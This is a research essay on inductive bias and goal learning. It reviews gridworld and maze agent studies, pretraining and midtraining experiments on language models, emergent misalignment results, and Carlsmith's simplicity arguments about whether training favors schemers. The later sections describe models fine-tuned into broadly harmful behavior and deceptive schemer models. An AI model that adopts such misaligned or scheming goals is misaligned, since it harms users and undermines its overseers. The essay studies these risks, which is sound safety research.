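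The one outlier among the 512 agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained had learned to reach a white line but strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Another agent did worse than random movement when both objects were lines in a single pure color, and it strongly favored purple lines. With one case in 512, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90 (at 95 percent confidence). The researchers also searched 22 measurements per agent for anything unusual, and a search that broad will usually find something.

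### How an earlier goal affects a later one

Large models go through several kinds of training in sequence, so it matters whether an early goal lasts through later training. Brown and Young studied this in 8×8 mazes. Their training objects were black, red or blue, and each was a cross, diamond, plus or ring. Each agent trained for 3 million steps on one object, and most then trained for another 3 million on a second. In some cases the maze also contained a distractor, a different object that earned no reward. Brown and Young tested the resulting 298 agents on 276 pairs of objects, including pairs with a new color and two new shapes.

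In a maze with one red cross and no distractor, "go to red things", "go to crosses", "go to red crosses" and "go to any object" all earn the same reward. The agents had orderly preferences between objects they had never seen together, although nothing in training required this. The evidence is that the fitted scores were 89.7 percent accurate, excluding near-ties.

Shape influenced these choices more than color on average, but the effect varied widely among shapes and colors. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things to diamonds. In a model that Brown and Young fitted to all the agents, the cross had a strength of 8.9, the plus and the ring 6.1 each, blue 4.8, red 4.5, the diamond 3.5 and black 1.6. Black was at a disadvantage because the maze walls are also black, so "go to black things"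 would send an agent into the walls and is not a competing objective.

Goals learned early persisted through later training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly favored blue things and diamonds, although neither had brought any reward in the second stage. The second stage also did nothing to discourage the old preference, because its mazes had no distractors and contained only the red cross.

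When the two goals shared a feature, the first goal also limited what the agent learned from the second. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red even more, but it valued crosses far less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. Because it already valued red, it had less to learn about the cross's shape. Brown and Young compare this to gradient starvation.

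Their model describes an object by a list φ of ten features, each 1 if the object has it and 0 if not. An agent's preferences depend on ten hidden numbers w, which a matrix S shared by all agents converts into a value for each feature. The value of an object is v = φ · Sw. Faced with objects a and b, the agent reaches a, reaches b or runs out of time with probabilities proportional to e^(v_a), e^(v_b) and 1.

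Training on a goal object raises its value until it reaches a fixed target, 1/τ. If φ is the goal object and training continues until nothing changes, the new numbers are

w_new = w + [ (1/τ − φ · Sw) / ‖Sᵀφ‖² ] Sᵀφ.

The numerator is the shortfall, the gap between the target and the object's current value. The settings of w that give the goal object exactly the target value form a flat surface, and training moves w to the nearest point on it. This move is called a *projection*. A second stage of training is another projection, starting from where the first one ended.

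In a simplified version where features do not affect one another and every value starts at zero, the formula divides the shortfall among the goal's features in proportion to their strengths. The fitted τ is 0.698, so the target is about 1.43, which corresponds to an 81 percent chance of reaching a lone object before time runs out.

Suppose the agent first trains on a red diamond. Red has a strength of 4.5 and the diamond 3.5, so red gets 4.5/8 of 1.43, or 0.80, and the diamond gets 0.63. The agent then trains on a red cross. This object is already worth 0.80 because it is red, which leaves a shortfall of 0.63. The cross has a strength of 8.9, so it gets 8.9/13.4 of the shortfall, or 0.42, and red gets the other 0.21. The table compares this with other training histories.

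| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Red cross only | 0.48 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.01 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.01 | 0.42 | 0.95 |

The last two agents trained on the same two objects in opposite orders. When choosing between a cross and a diamond of the same color, the first picks the cross 45 percent of the time and the second 63 percent, excluding episodes that time out. When the two goals share no features, the order makes no difference in this simplified model, and Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order in such cases either.

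The full model has 57 adjustable parameters for all 298 agents. It predicted the direction of preference in 88 percent of clear-cut pairs, or 79 percent when the researchers counted only episodes in which the agent reached an object. Its average prediction error was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for a model that gives every outcome equal probability. A model that considers only the last stage of training had an error of 0.204, so the earlier stage matters too. A model that treats the stages as simultaneous did almost as well as the full model, with an error of 0.153, so the order of the stages matters much less across the whole set.

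These results also affect how one should describe the agents' goals, because agents whose goals were simple conditions, like those in the invented gridworld, would not have graded preferences. Brown and Young calculated how well one could describe each agent by giving every feature a value and adding the values. By their figures, this achieves 88 percent of the improvement over equal probabilities that comes from scoring all 24 objects separately. The agents mostly seem to have learned a weighted sum of attractions, and the length of its description depends on how precisely one states the weights.

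Each of the 298 agents was trained with a single seed. Brown and Young argue that the many similar training histories serve as repetitions of one another. This is reasonable for averages over many agents, but less so for individual comparisons such as red cross against red diamond, because Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that changing only the seed can reverse an agent's preference.

### How much evidence does it take to change the goal?

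If an agent strongly prefers one goal, overcoming that preference should take many training levels that separate the goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how many by mixing such levels into training in three gridworlds, at rates from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. With ordinary training, agents needed about 10 percent separating levels to learn the intended goal when the proxy was a corner of the maze, and about the same in a version of Keys and Chests. They needed only about 1 percent in the environment with the cheese on a dish.

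Rare levels that separate the two goals can fail to have an effect because an agent can ignore them and lose little of its average score. Suppose the best possible score in any level is 1 and the worst is 0. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses nothing where the goals agree and at most 1 where they differ, so if a fraction α of the levels separates the goals, it loses at most α on average. Training that stops within ε of the best average score can therefore produce such an agent whenever α is no larger than ε. In the dish environment, longer training eventually corrected the goal when 1 level in 1,000 separated the goals. At lower rates, even 1.5 billion steps were not enough to match the best alternatives.

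These thresholds are much higher than the compression theory of training suggests. Based on the listed settings, the agents in the corner environment saw roughly 1.6 million levels. At a 1 percent share, about 16,000 of those were separating levels, yet the agents still went to the corner. In the theory's formula, a few dozen separating examples outweigh a 300-bit difference in length. For 16,000 to be too few, "go to the cheese" would have to be more than 100,000 bits longer than "go to the corner", which is not believable.

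The likely reason is that reward carries less information than a label. Training corrects a classifier's wrong answer by supplying the right one. An agent that goes to the corner and finds no cheese earns no reward, and it learns where the cheese was only if it comes across it by chance. A goal that the agent already pursues well also determines where it explores, and so what evidence it sees. Whichever goal it learns first therefore has an advantage unrelated to description length.

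Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried training on levels chosen for high *regret*, the difference between the best possible score in a level and the agent's score. An agent that goes to the corner has high regret in exactly those levels where the cheese is elsewhere. They prove that if an agent's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its score is within ε of the best possible on any mixture of the available levels, so it cannot pursue a seriously harmful proxy goal on any such mixture.

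One method stores levels with high regret and replays them, and a second also makes altered copies of them. Both usually increased the share of separating levels and reduced how often the agents went wrong. When the researchers supplied the true best score for each level, the second method worked in all three environments at every rate above zero. In Keys and Chests, it did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate the best score, because high scores there are too hard to reach by luck.

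Choosing levels by regret cannot help when every training level is ambiguous, because an agent with either goal has no regret on any of them. Starting from such levels, the second method succeeded only when the researchers let it alter them in ways that made the two goals earn different rewards, for example by moving the cheese. These methods change the evidence an agent receives but not its inductive bias.

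Another experiment by Abdel Sadek and colleagues does concern the bias. "Go to the cheese" and "go to the dish" are equally long, and the two objects play symmetrical parts in the maze. The agent receives the maze as a stack of grids, each marking the positions of one kind of thing. In the main experiments, the researchers gave the cheese one grid and repeated the dish's position in six. When they gave the dish only one grid as well, ordinary training was fairly resistant to the wrong goal, even with few levels that separated the two goals. Extra copies added no information but made agents much more likely to pursue the dish. Salience alone can therefore change which of two equally long goals an agent learns, as Hermann and colleagues found for classifiers.

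### Comparing color and shape

If networks preferred simple features, and color were simpler than shape, color should win everywhere. It does not.

| Study | Networks | Choice when color and shape conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Scimeca and colleagues | Image classifiers | Color, almost always |
| Langosco and colleagues | Maze agents trained on a yellow line | Color, 89 percent of the time |
| Ramanauskas and Şimşek | Similar agents in a smaller maze | Varies with the color grid that the agent uses |
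| Brown and Young | Maze agents trained on twelve kinds of object | Shape on average, color for some objects |

Part of the disagreement may come from how hard each shape is to detect. In the images that Scimeca and colleagues used, a shape can appear at many sizes, angles and positions, and shape took far more parameters to learn than color. Brown and Young always drew a cross as the same small, upright pattern of pixels, lined up with the squares of the maze. The first layer of their network matches fixed patterns at evenly spaced positions, so one detector could find a cross in any square, which may make a cross as easy to detect there as a color.

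If so, "shape" has no fixed rank in complexity, because how hard it is to detect depends on the pictures and the network. A measure computed separately for each environment, such as the size of the smallest network that can learn each cue, might still predict all four results, but none of the reinforcement-learning studies computed one. These studies also differ in architecture, backgrounds and the number of pixels each object covers, any of which could change the outcome.

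None of the five studies varies the description length of the goals while keeping everything else the same. "Go to yellow things" and "go to lines" are equally long, as are "go to the cheese" and "go to the dish". Where one goal is clearly shorter, as with the shields, the trees and the bot, the agent also had more practice at that goal or received a stronger signal about it. The studies therefore provide direct evidence that salience and training history affect an agent's goal, but only indirect evidence that description length does.

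Brown and Young's maze could test for an effect of goal length with only modest changes. Distractors in training could create the same ambiguity as in the invented gridworld. Swapping the features between the long and short goals would matter even more in the maze, because a cross is almost twice as strong a cue as red in their model. Each version would need many seeds.

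## Does pretraining change which explanation of the data a language model adopts?

Most of the networks in the experiments so far started from random parameters. Developers instead fine-tune a language model after it has been pretrained. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict missing or upcoming words in a very large collection of text. In *fine-tuning*, developers train it further on a much smaller set of examples of the behavior they want. The model already has many of the relevant concepts from pretraining, so if the examples fit two goals, it may need only a small change to learn a goal built from those concepts.

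Marty and colleagues argue from their compression theory that pretraining reduces the number of bits needed to describe a complex rule, so a model can adopt the rule from fewer examples. They did not test this prediction. In the earlier example of their switching formula, the complex rule is 300 bits longer than its rival but saves 0.1 bit per example, so the model switches to it after 3,000 examples. If pretraining has already supplied 290 of the 300 bits, the model switches after 100. If pretraining has supplied 310, the complex rule is 10 bits shorter than its rival, and the model should choose it even on an ambiguous training set.

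A ranking of goals measured on untrained networks may therefore be wrong for a pretrained model. Forethought's *How important is the model spec if alignment fails?* tentatively applies the same idea to values. If a value is common in the pretraining text, the model may only need to learn a pointer to a concept it already has, however many bits that pointer takes.

### Early tests, from 2020 and 2021

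Warstadt and colleagues tested RoBERTa, a 2019 model that learns to fill in missing words. They paired four grammatical features with five surface features to make 20 ambiguous classification tasks. In one task, every positive training sentence has a main verb ending in "-ing" and contains the word "the", so a model can use either feature. They pretrained three models on each of four amounts of text and also tested the public version of RoBERTa. The table shows how many separating examples it took for the grammatical rule to overtake the surface rule.

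| Words of pretraining text | Share of separating examples needed |
|---|---|
| 1 million | More than 1 percent |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3 and 1 percent |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1 and 0.3 percent |
| About 30 billion (public version) | Close to none |

Even after little pretraining, most of the models could learn the grammatical features when the data allowed no other rule. They began to prefer those features only after far more pretraining, so a model does not necessarily use a concept it has.

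The public version usually ignored the word "the" and relied on grammar, although looking for one word is a much shorter rule than finding the main verb. But this preference depended on the surface feature. The models strongly favored sorting sentences by title case and rarely sorted them by length, even with little pretraining, although both rules are short to program. The comparison is also less reliable at the largest amount of pretraining, because it included only one public model, whose training text had sources, such as news, that the others lacked.

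Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, used prequential code length to measure how easily a model can extract each feature before the features compete. They first trained small LSTMs, with no pretraining, to classify lists of ten numbers. The intended feature varied, but the competing feature was always whether the list contained a 2, which took about 400 bits to learn.

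| Intended rule | A Python version | Characters | Code length, in thousands of bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list contains a 1 | `1 in x` | 6 | 0.29 |
| The first two numbers match | `x[0]==x[1]` | 10 | 176 |
| Some two neighbors match | `any(a==b for a,b in zip(x,x[1:]))` | 33 | 242 |
| The first and last numbers match | `x[0]==x[-1]` | 11 | 398 |

When the intended rule was "contains a 1", the network made no errors once 0.1 percent of the training examples distinguished it from "contains a 2". When the intended rule was "first and last match", the network kept relying on the presence of a 2 even when a large share of the examples contradicted that rule. Program length does not explain the difference, because the program for "first and last match" is only five characters longer than `2 in x`.

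However, the code lengths are hard to interpret as descriptions of the rules. Sending the 200,000 labels without a model would take 200,000 bits, and two of the rules have longer codes than that. Lovering and colleagues attribute the excess to networks overfitting small amounts of data, which leads them to make confident wrong predictions.

They then fine-tuned pretrained models, including BERT and GPT-2, to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, using 20 datasets that paired a grammatical rule with a shortcut. The easier the grammatical feature was to extract after pretraining, relative to the shortcut, the less evidence the model needed to adopt it. This supports the idea that pretraining changes the ranking of rules. Like other results based on prequential code length, it doesn't settle whether shorter goals are easier to learn.

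### Narrow and general harm

A more recent example is *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a language model on a narrow kind of harmful example makes it harmful in many unrelated situations. Turner, Soligo and colleagues report that a survey of experts, conducted before the discovery was published, showed it to be highly unexpected. Suppose the fine-tuning data consist of dangerous answers to medical questions. Both "give harmful medical advice" and "be harmful" fit these data. The general rule is shorter because it doesn't specify a subject, but only for a learner that already has a concept of harm.

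Turner and colleagues produced the effect in models with as few as 500 million parameters, and also with a single rank-1 *adapter*, a small set of extra parameters that fine-tuning adjusts while the original ones stay fixed. A rank-1 adapter multiplies one column of numbers by one row and adds the result to a table of weights. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, fine-tuning then adjusts 2,000 numbers instead of a million.

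A small change can therefore be enough to make a pretrained model generally harmful. The adapter's size is an upper bound on the conditional complexity of the general rule, given what the model has already learned. To show that the narrow rule requires a larger change, an experimenter also has to train the model on the narrow rule alone, by adding good answers on other subjects, and compare how large a change each rule requires and how well each survives random disturbances.

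Language models often learn the general rule, at least in part. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, fine-tuned a model with 120 billion parameters on about 18,000 harmful answers about medicine, finance and extreme sports. The model then gave harmful advice on 49 percent of new questions about those subjects. It also misbehaved 41 percent of the time across six broader tests, including tests of its stated goals and its willingness to carry out an attack. The tests differ too much to compare the two rates closely, but the model clearly misbehaved often outside the subjects it was fine-tuned on.

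*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the phenomenon is more brittle than earlier work implied. A few good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost immediately, mostly because the answers in the two datasets differed in length. After the researchers equalized the lengths, they could repeatedly make models misaligned and then aligned again. A model may therefore respond to a surface property that is part of neither the narrow nor the general rule, which is another reason to check for goals that nobody listed.

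### Changing the outcome with earlier documents

If pretraining affects which rule is easy for a model to learn, adding documents before fine-tuning should change the result of the same fine-tuning. Researchers call this intermediate stage *midtraining*. O'Brien and colleagues used it to introduce a third rule. Their documents described AI systems that behave harmfully when a newly invented marker is present and normally when it is absent. They then fine-tuned the model on the harmful answers, with the marker in every prompt, so "be harmful when the marker is present" also fit the data.

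Tested without the marker, the model gave harmful advice 21 percent of the time and misbehaved in 17 percent of the broader tests. The rates were 49 and 41 percent for a model that saw the same prompts in fine-tuning but had not read the documents. The rule with the marker is longer than "be harmful", so the documents apparently made a longer rule easier to adopt. The comparison is imperfect because the model without the documents also processed the marker as several ordinary word fragments instead of one new symbol.

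The method did not work reliably in related models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. Prompts that resembled those used in fine-tuning brought some of the harmful behavior back even without the marker. Openly requesting harmful advice in the fine-tuning prompts, a simpler method, reduced the narrow harm more and the broad harm about as much.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment much closer to the ideal one, because its two goals clearly differ in length. A model acts as a clerk who assigns crews to trading voyages in an invented world. One goal is to hire the cheapest crew. The other is to follow a charter that never mentions cost. Three of the charter's clauses determine which crews qualify, based on skill, specialty and the number of runs that week. The other four rank the qualified crews, first by fewest runs that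 year and then by three successive tie-breakers.

In one training example, a voyage of difficulty 4 needs three sailors for five days. A crew called Kest has skill 5 and charges 40 coins up front, 20 per sailor per day and 65 for its specialty, or 40 + 300 + 65 = 405 in total. The next cheapest crew costs 510, and no other crew has a skill above 3, so Kest is the right choice under both goals. All 8,192 examples in the main fine-tuning set are ambiguous in this way.

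Before fine-tuning, each model was trained on documents about clerks who follow the charter, documents about clerks who minimize cost, or unrelated text. The table shows the models' choices after fine-tuning, in cases where the two goals conflicted. Each pair of figures gives the percentage of choices for the cheapest crew, then the percentage for the charter's crew.

| Model and amount of document text | Unrelated text | Charter documents | Cost documents |
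|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters, 50 million tokens | 84 / 9 | 80 / 12 | 84 / 9 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion, 50 million tokens | 69 / 22 | 29 / 65 | 81 / 12 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion, 190 million tokens | 47 / 43 | 20 / 75 | 84 / 12 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, 110 billion, 190 million tokens | 55 / 37 | 7 / 90 | 92 / 5 |

Except in the smallest model, the same fine-tuning data led to opposite goals depending on the pretraining data. This is strong evidence that the prior over goals depends on the particular pretrained model and not only on its architecture. Each figure comes from one training run, but the pattern holds for three models.

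The column for unrelated text is the most relevant to the simplicity assumption. With no documents about either goal, all four models chose the cheapest crew more often than the charter's. Finding the cheapest crew takes a shorter program, with one sum and one comparison, while applying the charter takes three tests and up to four comparisons in order. The preference for the cheapest crew was small in the larger models and unstable. The 27-billion-parameter model chose that crew 47 to 66 percent of the time across runs with different amounts of unrelated text. In an earlier run with a somewhat different recipe, GLM-4.5-Air chose the charter's crew more often, by 53 to 40.

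That lead may also have causes other than length. Baines and colleagues acknowledge that models already know the profit motive from pretraining, while the charter is new to them. The cost goal also lost out when price differences were small, so the researchers widened them until models could reliably tell which crew was cheapest. The split between the two goals therefore depends partly on how noticeable the researchers made the price.

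The effect of the documents is ambiguous too. They explained the charter, which could make it an easier concept to use, but they also described AI clerks whose purpose was to follow it, so a model could have learned from them what such a clerk is expected to do. About half of the documents contained worked examples of applying the charter. When Baines and colleagues replaced these examples with general descriptions in the 12-billion-parameter model's documents, its share of charter choices fell from 65 to 37 percent, while the share with unrelated text was 22 percent.

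### How durable is the effect?

A small amount of contrary evidence overcame the effect of the documents. Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples, or 2 percent, with cases in which the goals conflicted and the cheapest crew was correct. The GLM model that had read the charter documents then followed the charter in 13 percent of conflicts instead of 90. When the replacement examples favored the charter instead, the model that had read the cost documents chose the cheapest crew in 46 percent of conflicts, down from 92, and followed the charter in 38 percent.

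If the compression theory applies here, the first result limits how much the documents can have favored the charter. Recording which 2 percent of 8,192 answers depart from the charter takes about 1,160 bits. With five crews per voyage, recording which of the other four was correct takes two more bits per exception, bringing the total to about 1,490. Since the model abandoned the charter, the documents had made it at most about 1,490 bits shorter to encode than the cost goal. That is a very small effect for 190 million tokens of text, though it would be more than enough to change which goal the model learns when the goals differ by a few clauses.

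The contrary examples changed the model's actions much more than its statements. In conversation, the GLM model fine-tuned on the mixture showed knowledge of the charter, recited it and stated a preference for rules over profit about as often as the model fine-tuned only on ambiguous examples. But as the charter's crew became more expensive, the model fine-tuned on the mixture abandoned the charter increasingly often, while the other model kept following it. As with RoBERTa's grammatical features, knowledge of a concept did not determine whether the model acted on it.

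Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect. In a version of Gemma 4 trained by reward on the ambiguous task, without written reasoning, the charter documents changed the choices by only 8 percentage points, and the model mostly chose the cheapest crew with or without them. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it often used ideas from the charter to narrow the options, and sometimes quoted it, but still chose the cheapest crew.

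Another part of the same study separates two ways in which documents can act. They may change a model's behavior directly, whatever the fine-tuning data, or they may change what the model learns from those data. To isolate the second effect, Baines and colleagues calculate

(both − fine-tuning only) − (documents only − neither),

where each term is the rate of the behavior after that training. For the charter and GLM-4.5-Air, this gives (90 − 37) − (33 − 16) = 36 percentage points, so most of the change does come from a different reading of the fine-tuning data. The figure is rough, because before fine-tuning many of the answers contained no readable choice.

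The same calculation gave weaker results when Baines and colleagues repeated an experiment by Li and colleagues in six other models. In this experiment, documents attribute a liking for cream cheese either to its low price or to its being American. The fine-tuning data include the liking but not the reason, and the experiment tests whether the model comes to favor cheap things or American things in general. Of the twelve combinations of model and reason, six showed a clear effect, one a borderline effect and five none.

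The timing of the documents matters, just as the order of training matters for maze agents. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that text about the behavior of AI systems changed a model's rate of misalignment more when the text came later in pretraining. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that the effects of such text tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason, and did not extend to more realistic tests. Earlier documents can affect which of two goals a model learns if later training doesn't settle it, but later training often does.

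### A test with known lengths

These studies vary how much text a model was trained on, what its documents describe, and whether a rule is narrow or general. None varies the length of a goal, as written in a specified language, while keeping its familiarity constant. For example, the charter is both longer and less familiar than the cost goal. "Be harmful" is shorter than "give harmful medical advice", but it also describes a kind of character common in fiction.

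One could adapt the invented gridworld for a pretrained model by describing each room in text. Arghal and colleagues showed that a language model can navigate small text grids, but also that it brings associations with it. When they placed a useless key in the grid, the model picked it up in 17 percent of episodes. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one contained the key, the model collected it 67 percent of the time. Pretraining may well have made the key attractive, since keys usually matter in stories and games.

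To avoid such associations, the experimenter can invent three properties, "dax", "fep" and "lum", each of which an object either has or lacks. In the small language used earlier, "touch a dax object" takes 4 bits and "touch an object that is fep and lum" takes 10. The ambiguous training rooms would have the same structure as before, and each property would define the short goal for a different third of the models.

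Before fine-tuning, the models would read one of three sets of documents, all of which mention the three properties equally often:

- The first set never mentions "fep" and "lum" together.
- The second set often describes objects that are both fep and lum, but has no name for them.
- The third set describes the same objects just as often and calls them "wugs".

The documents would never describe anyone as wanting anything, which avoids the main ambiguity in the charter experiment. Three properties with two values each use six of the language's eight codes, so "wug" can be assigned one of the two left over. "Touch a wug" is then 4 bits long, the same as the short goal.

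If the choice depends on a goal's length given the concepts the model already has, the third set should raise the share of models that pursue wugs, and the second should have little effect. If it depends on familiarity, both sets should raise that share. If neither set does, either pretraining influences the choice less than the compression theory implies, or the model did not absorb the new word. To check whether it absorbed the word, the experimenter can measure the prequential code length of each goal separately, starting from each of the three midtrained models before it sees the ambiguous data.

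A measure that depends less on learning speed is the *local learning coefficient*, which Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, describe as a way to quantify the complexity of a trained network's solution. A lower coefficient λ corresponds to a broader region of parameters that work about equally well. For Bayesian learning from a large number n of examples, their formula implies that two solutions with equal losses have odds of roughly

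P(solution 1) / P(solution 2) ∝ n^(λ₂ − λ₁).

If the coefficients differ by 0.5, using ten times as many ambiguous examples multiplies the odds in favor of the simpler solution by √10, or about 3.2. In the compression theory, adding ambiguous data doesn't change the gap between the two goals. Repeating the experiment with 1,000 and 10,000 ambiguous episodes would therefore test the two theories against each other. Both theories describe idealized learners, so gradient descent may not match either.

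With 100 fine-tuned adapters for each set of documents, a fall from 70 to 50 percent in the share of models that choose the short goal would be about 2.9 standard errors. Adapters that start from the same midtrained model share any chance effects of that stage, so the experimenter would also have to repeat the midtraining several times. Midtraining takes the most compute, and a very small model may not be adequate for the experiment. In the experiments by Baines and colleagues, no amount of documents they tried had an effect on the 4-billion-parameter model, while 19 million tokens of charter documents raised the 12-billion-parameter model's share of charter choices from 18 to 49 percent.

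## What would these results show about the goals of frontier systems?

Suppose the "wug" experiment supported the simplicity argument, and most models pursued whichever goal was shorter given the concepts they already had. That would be a finding about fine-tuned models in small text rooms. *Frontier systems*, the most capable models of their time, are larger and go through much longer training. A conclusion about their goals needs several premises:

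1. On ambiguous training data, small networks favor the rule with the shorter description, and they favor it because it is shorter.
2. Agents that pursue outcomes have the same preference among goals.
3. The preference persists in the architectures that developers use, at far larger scale, and in models that have already learned most of the relevant concepts.
4. The preference still affects the final goal after several stages of training on data that are only partly ambiguous.
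5. The goals available to a frontier model differ enough in complexity for the preference to matter.
6. Therefore, frontier training favors simpler goals.

The argument about schemers also needs the premise that the simplest available goals are ones that give a model a reason to scheme.

Experiments with image classifiers and sequence models are relevant to the first premise. The networks clearly preferred some rules to others, but program length often failed to predict which rule a network learned, so these experiments give little support to the words "because it is shorter". Experiments with maze and gridworld agents are relevant to the second premise. To check whether agents that missed the cheese were pursuing something else, Abdel Sadek and colleagues rescored them with a reward for reaching the corner or the dish, which had not been used in training. Agents that did badly at getting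 the cheese tended to score well on this reward, so they had kept their skills and were using them to pursue the proxy. This is good evidence that the agents had goals, but not that they preferred short ones.

Experiments with pretrained language models, such as the one with the clerk who hires crews, are relevant to the third premise. Studies that vary the amount or order of the data are relevant to the fourth. The fifth is about frontier models themselves, and the only available figures are rough estimates.

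If someone gives each of the five premises an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. A toy experiment that raises the first premise to 95 percent raises the total only to 39 percent. The conclusion could still be true for other reasons, so its probability may differ from these figures. For example, large models might have a bias that small ones lack.

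### How far should a positive result move anyone?

To update on a result, one multiplies the odds of a claim by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the result if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here the claim is that frontier training favors simpler goals, and the result is that small agents prefer the shorter of two goals. Suppose the result has a probability of 90 percent if the claim is true and 70 percent if it is false (both figures are invented). The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3. An observer who gave the claim a probability of 50 percent would raise it to 56 percent, and one who began at 20 percent would move to 24 percent.

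Finding that small agents tend to learn simpler goals would be only weak evidence about the goals of frontier models, because skeptics expect that result too. Even Belrose and Pope don't deny that networks have inductive biases. A skeptic can accept that small agents have this tendency and still doubt that it matters in a frontier model.

With the same figures, a negative result is more informative than a positive one. The believer gives it a 10 percent chance and the skeptic 30 percent, so the likelihood ratio is one third, and an observer who starts out 50 percent confident in the believer's view drops to 25 percent. But both sides think a negative result is less likely than a positive one.

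Repeating the experiment doesn't add much evidence either. Ten independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.3, would have a combined ratio of about 14. But after the first few positive results, believers and skeptics both expect the next similar experiment to succeed, so its ratio is close to 1.

### Which results would separate the two views?

If agents choose the shorter goal because of its length, their preference should grow with the difference in length. In the invented gridworld, the experimenter could compare "red", which is 4 bits long, with goals that have two, three and four tests, which are 10, 16 and 22 bits long. Suppose 70 percent of agents choose "red" over the 10-bit goal, as in the earlier example. If each extra bit has the same effect on the odds, about 84 percent should choose it over the 16-bit goal and 93 percent over the 22-bit goal. If agents instead favor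 goals that depend on a single property, whatever the difference in length, the share should stay near 70 percent. A hundred agents per comparison would be enough to tell 93 percent from 70.

The preference should also persist when the experimenter swaps the properties between the short and long goals, so that salience cannot explain it. It should appear in several architectures, including transformers, and not weaken as models grow. If the believer gives this whole pattern a probability of 60 percent and the skeptic gives it 15 percent, then seeing the pattern gives a likelihood ratio of 4 and moves an observer from 50 percent to 80 percent. If the pattern does not appear, the ratio is 0.40/0.85, or about 0.47, and the same observer falls to 32 percent.

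The evidence on architecture and scale is mixed. Changing only the activation function changed which rule some image networks learned. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) mentions in passing that larger networks often show a simplicity bias. But in the crew-hiring experiment, the larger models had a weaker preference for the cheapest crew. This is at most a hint that the bias might weaken with scale.

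### How large could the advantage of a simple goal be?

Even a real preference for short goals has little effect if the available goals are almost equally short. Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments*, estimates how much a schemer could save, starting with the cost of representing a concept:

- A model like GPT-4 has roughly a trillion parameters.
- Suppose that at most 1 percent of them, or 10 billion, represent concepts as complex as honesty.
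- Suppose that the model knows at least 10,000 such concepts.
- Each concept then takes at most about 10 billion / 10,000 = 1 million parameters.

If a schemer's goal took only one parameter, leaving out the concept of honesty would save 999,999 parameters, or about a millionth of the model. This assumes that honesty takes a million parameters, which is an upper limit on the average for a concept, and honesty could take more than the average. But Carlsmith thinks the estimate is conservative, and a schemer needs the concept anyway.

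The relevant measure is therefore the complexity added by pursuing a concept that the model already has. The goal can be pictured as a *pointer*, a short instruction such as "go for that", where "that" refers to a concept in the model's world model. Carlsmith compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Suppose the model stores its concepts in a numbered list, with pleasure at position 15 and *wabi-sabi* at position 125,355. Writing down the first number takes 4 bits and the second takes 17. *Wabi-sabi* may take thousands more parameters to represent than pleasure, but pointing to it takes only 13 more bits.

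To set an upper limit, Carlsmith supposes that the world model contains 2⁵⁰ concepts, or about 10¹⁵. This is generous, at about a thousand times the number of parameters. A different 50-bit string can label each concept, so an efficient code needs at most 50 bits on average. If the simplest goal of a well-performing non-schemer has a pointer of average length, and each parameter stores one bit, a schemer saves at most 50 parameters, or one part in 20 billion of the model's capacity.

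If training favors simple goals only because they leave more parameters for other work, saving fifty parameters out of a trillion would make almost no difference, so the bias could be real but far too small to matter. Slight evidence against the simpler goal would also outweigh the bias. If 0.1 percent of training examples separate two goals whose lengths differ by 50 bits, then by the switching formula from the compression theory, the evidence outweighs that difference after about 4,400 examples, only four or five of which separate the goals.

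However, a saving that takes up a tiny share of capacity can still have a large effect on probability. If each extra bit halves the volume of parameter space that a goal occupies, a 50-bit advantage multiplies the odds by 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. A weaker bias could matter too. In the hypothetical gridworld result, a 6-bit difference gave odds of 70 to 30. At the same rate, 50 bits would give odds of more than a thousand to one, but at a tenth of that rate, only about two to one. Toy experiments would therefore be more useful if they measured how much each bit changes the odds, as well as which goal wins. Even then, a bit in the gridworld's language might not have the same effect as a bit in a pointer.

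The intended goal may also involve more than one concept. A developer might want a model to weigh twenty considerations against one another. Twenty 50-bit pointers would take 1,000 bits, and specifying how much weight each consideration gets would take more. Hubinger expects complex training objectives to favor deception because of this kind of growth.

In the discussion of *Sticky goals*, a reader objected that a deceptive model also needs a pointer to the training objective, since it has to pursue that objective for the time being. Someone replied that the deceptive model can work out the objective while it runs, without storing a pointer in its weights. But an aligned model could run the same procedure and adopt the output as its goal. After talking with Hubinger, one participant accepted his view for cases where the simplicity bias is very strong. The world model might then contain little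 more than physics, with no ready-made concept of the training objective to point to.

So the disagreement depends partly on whether trained models store such concepts. Current language models seem to store many of them, and changing a small number of a model's parameters can make it generally harmful. Carlsmith's picture therefore seems to describe these models better than a world model of bare physics does, though he doubts that real networks contain anything as tidy as a list with pointers.

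### What small experiments leave out

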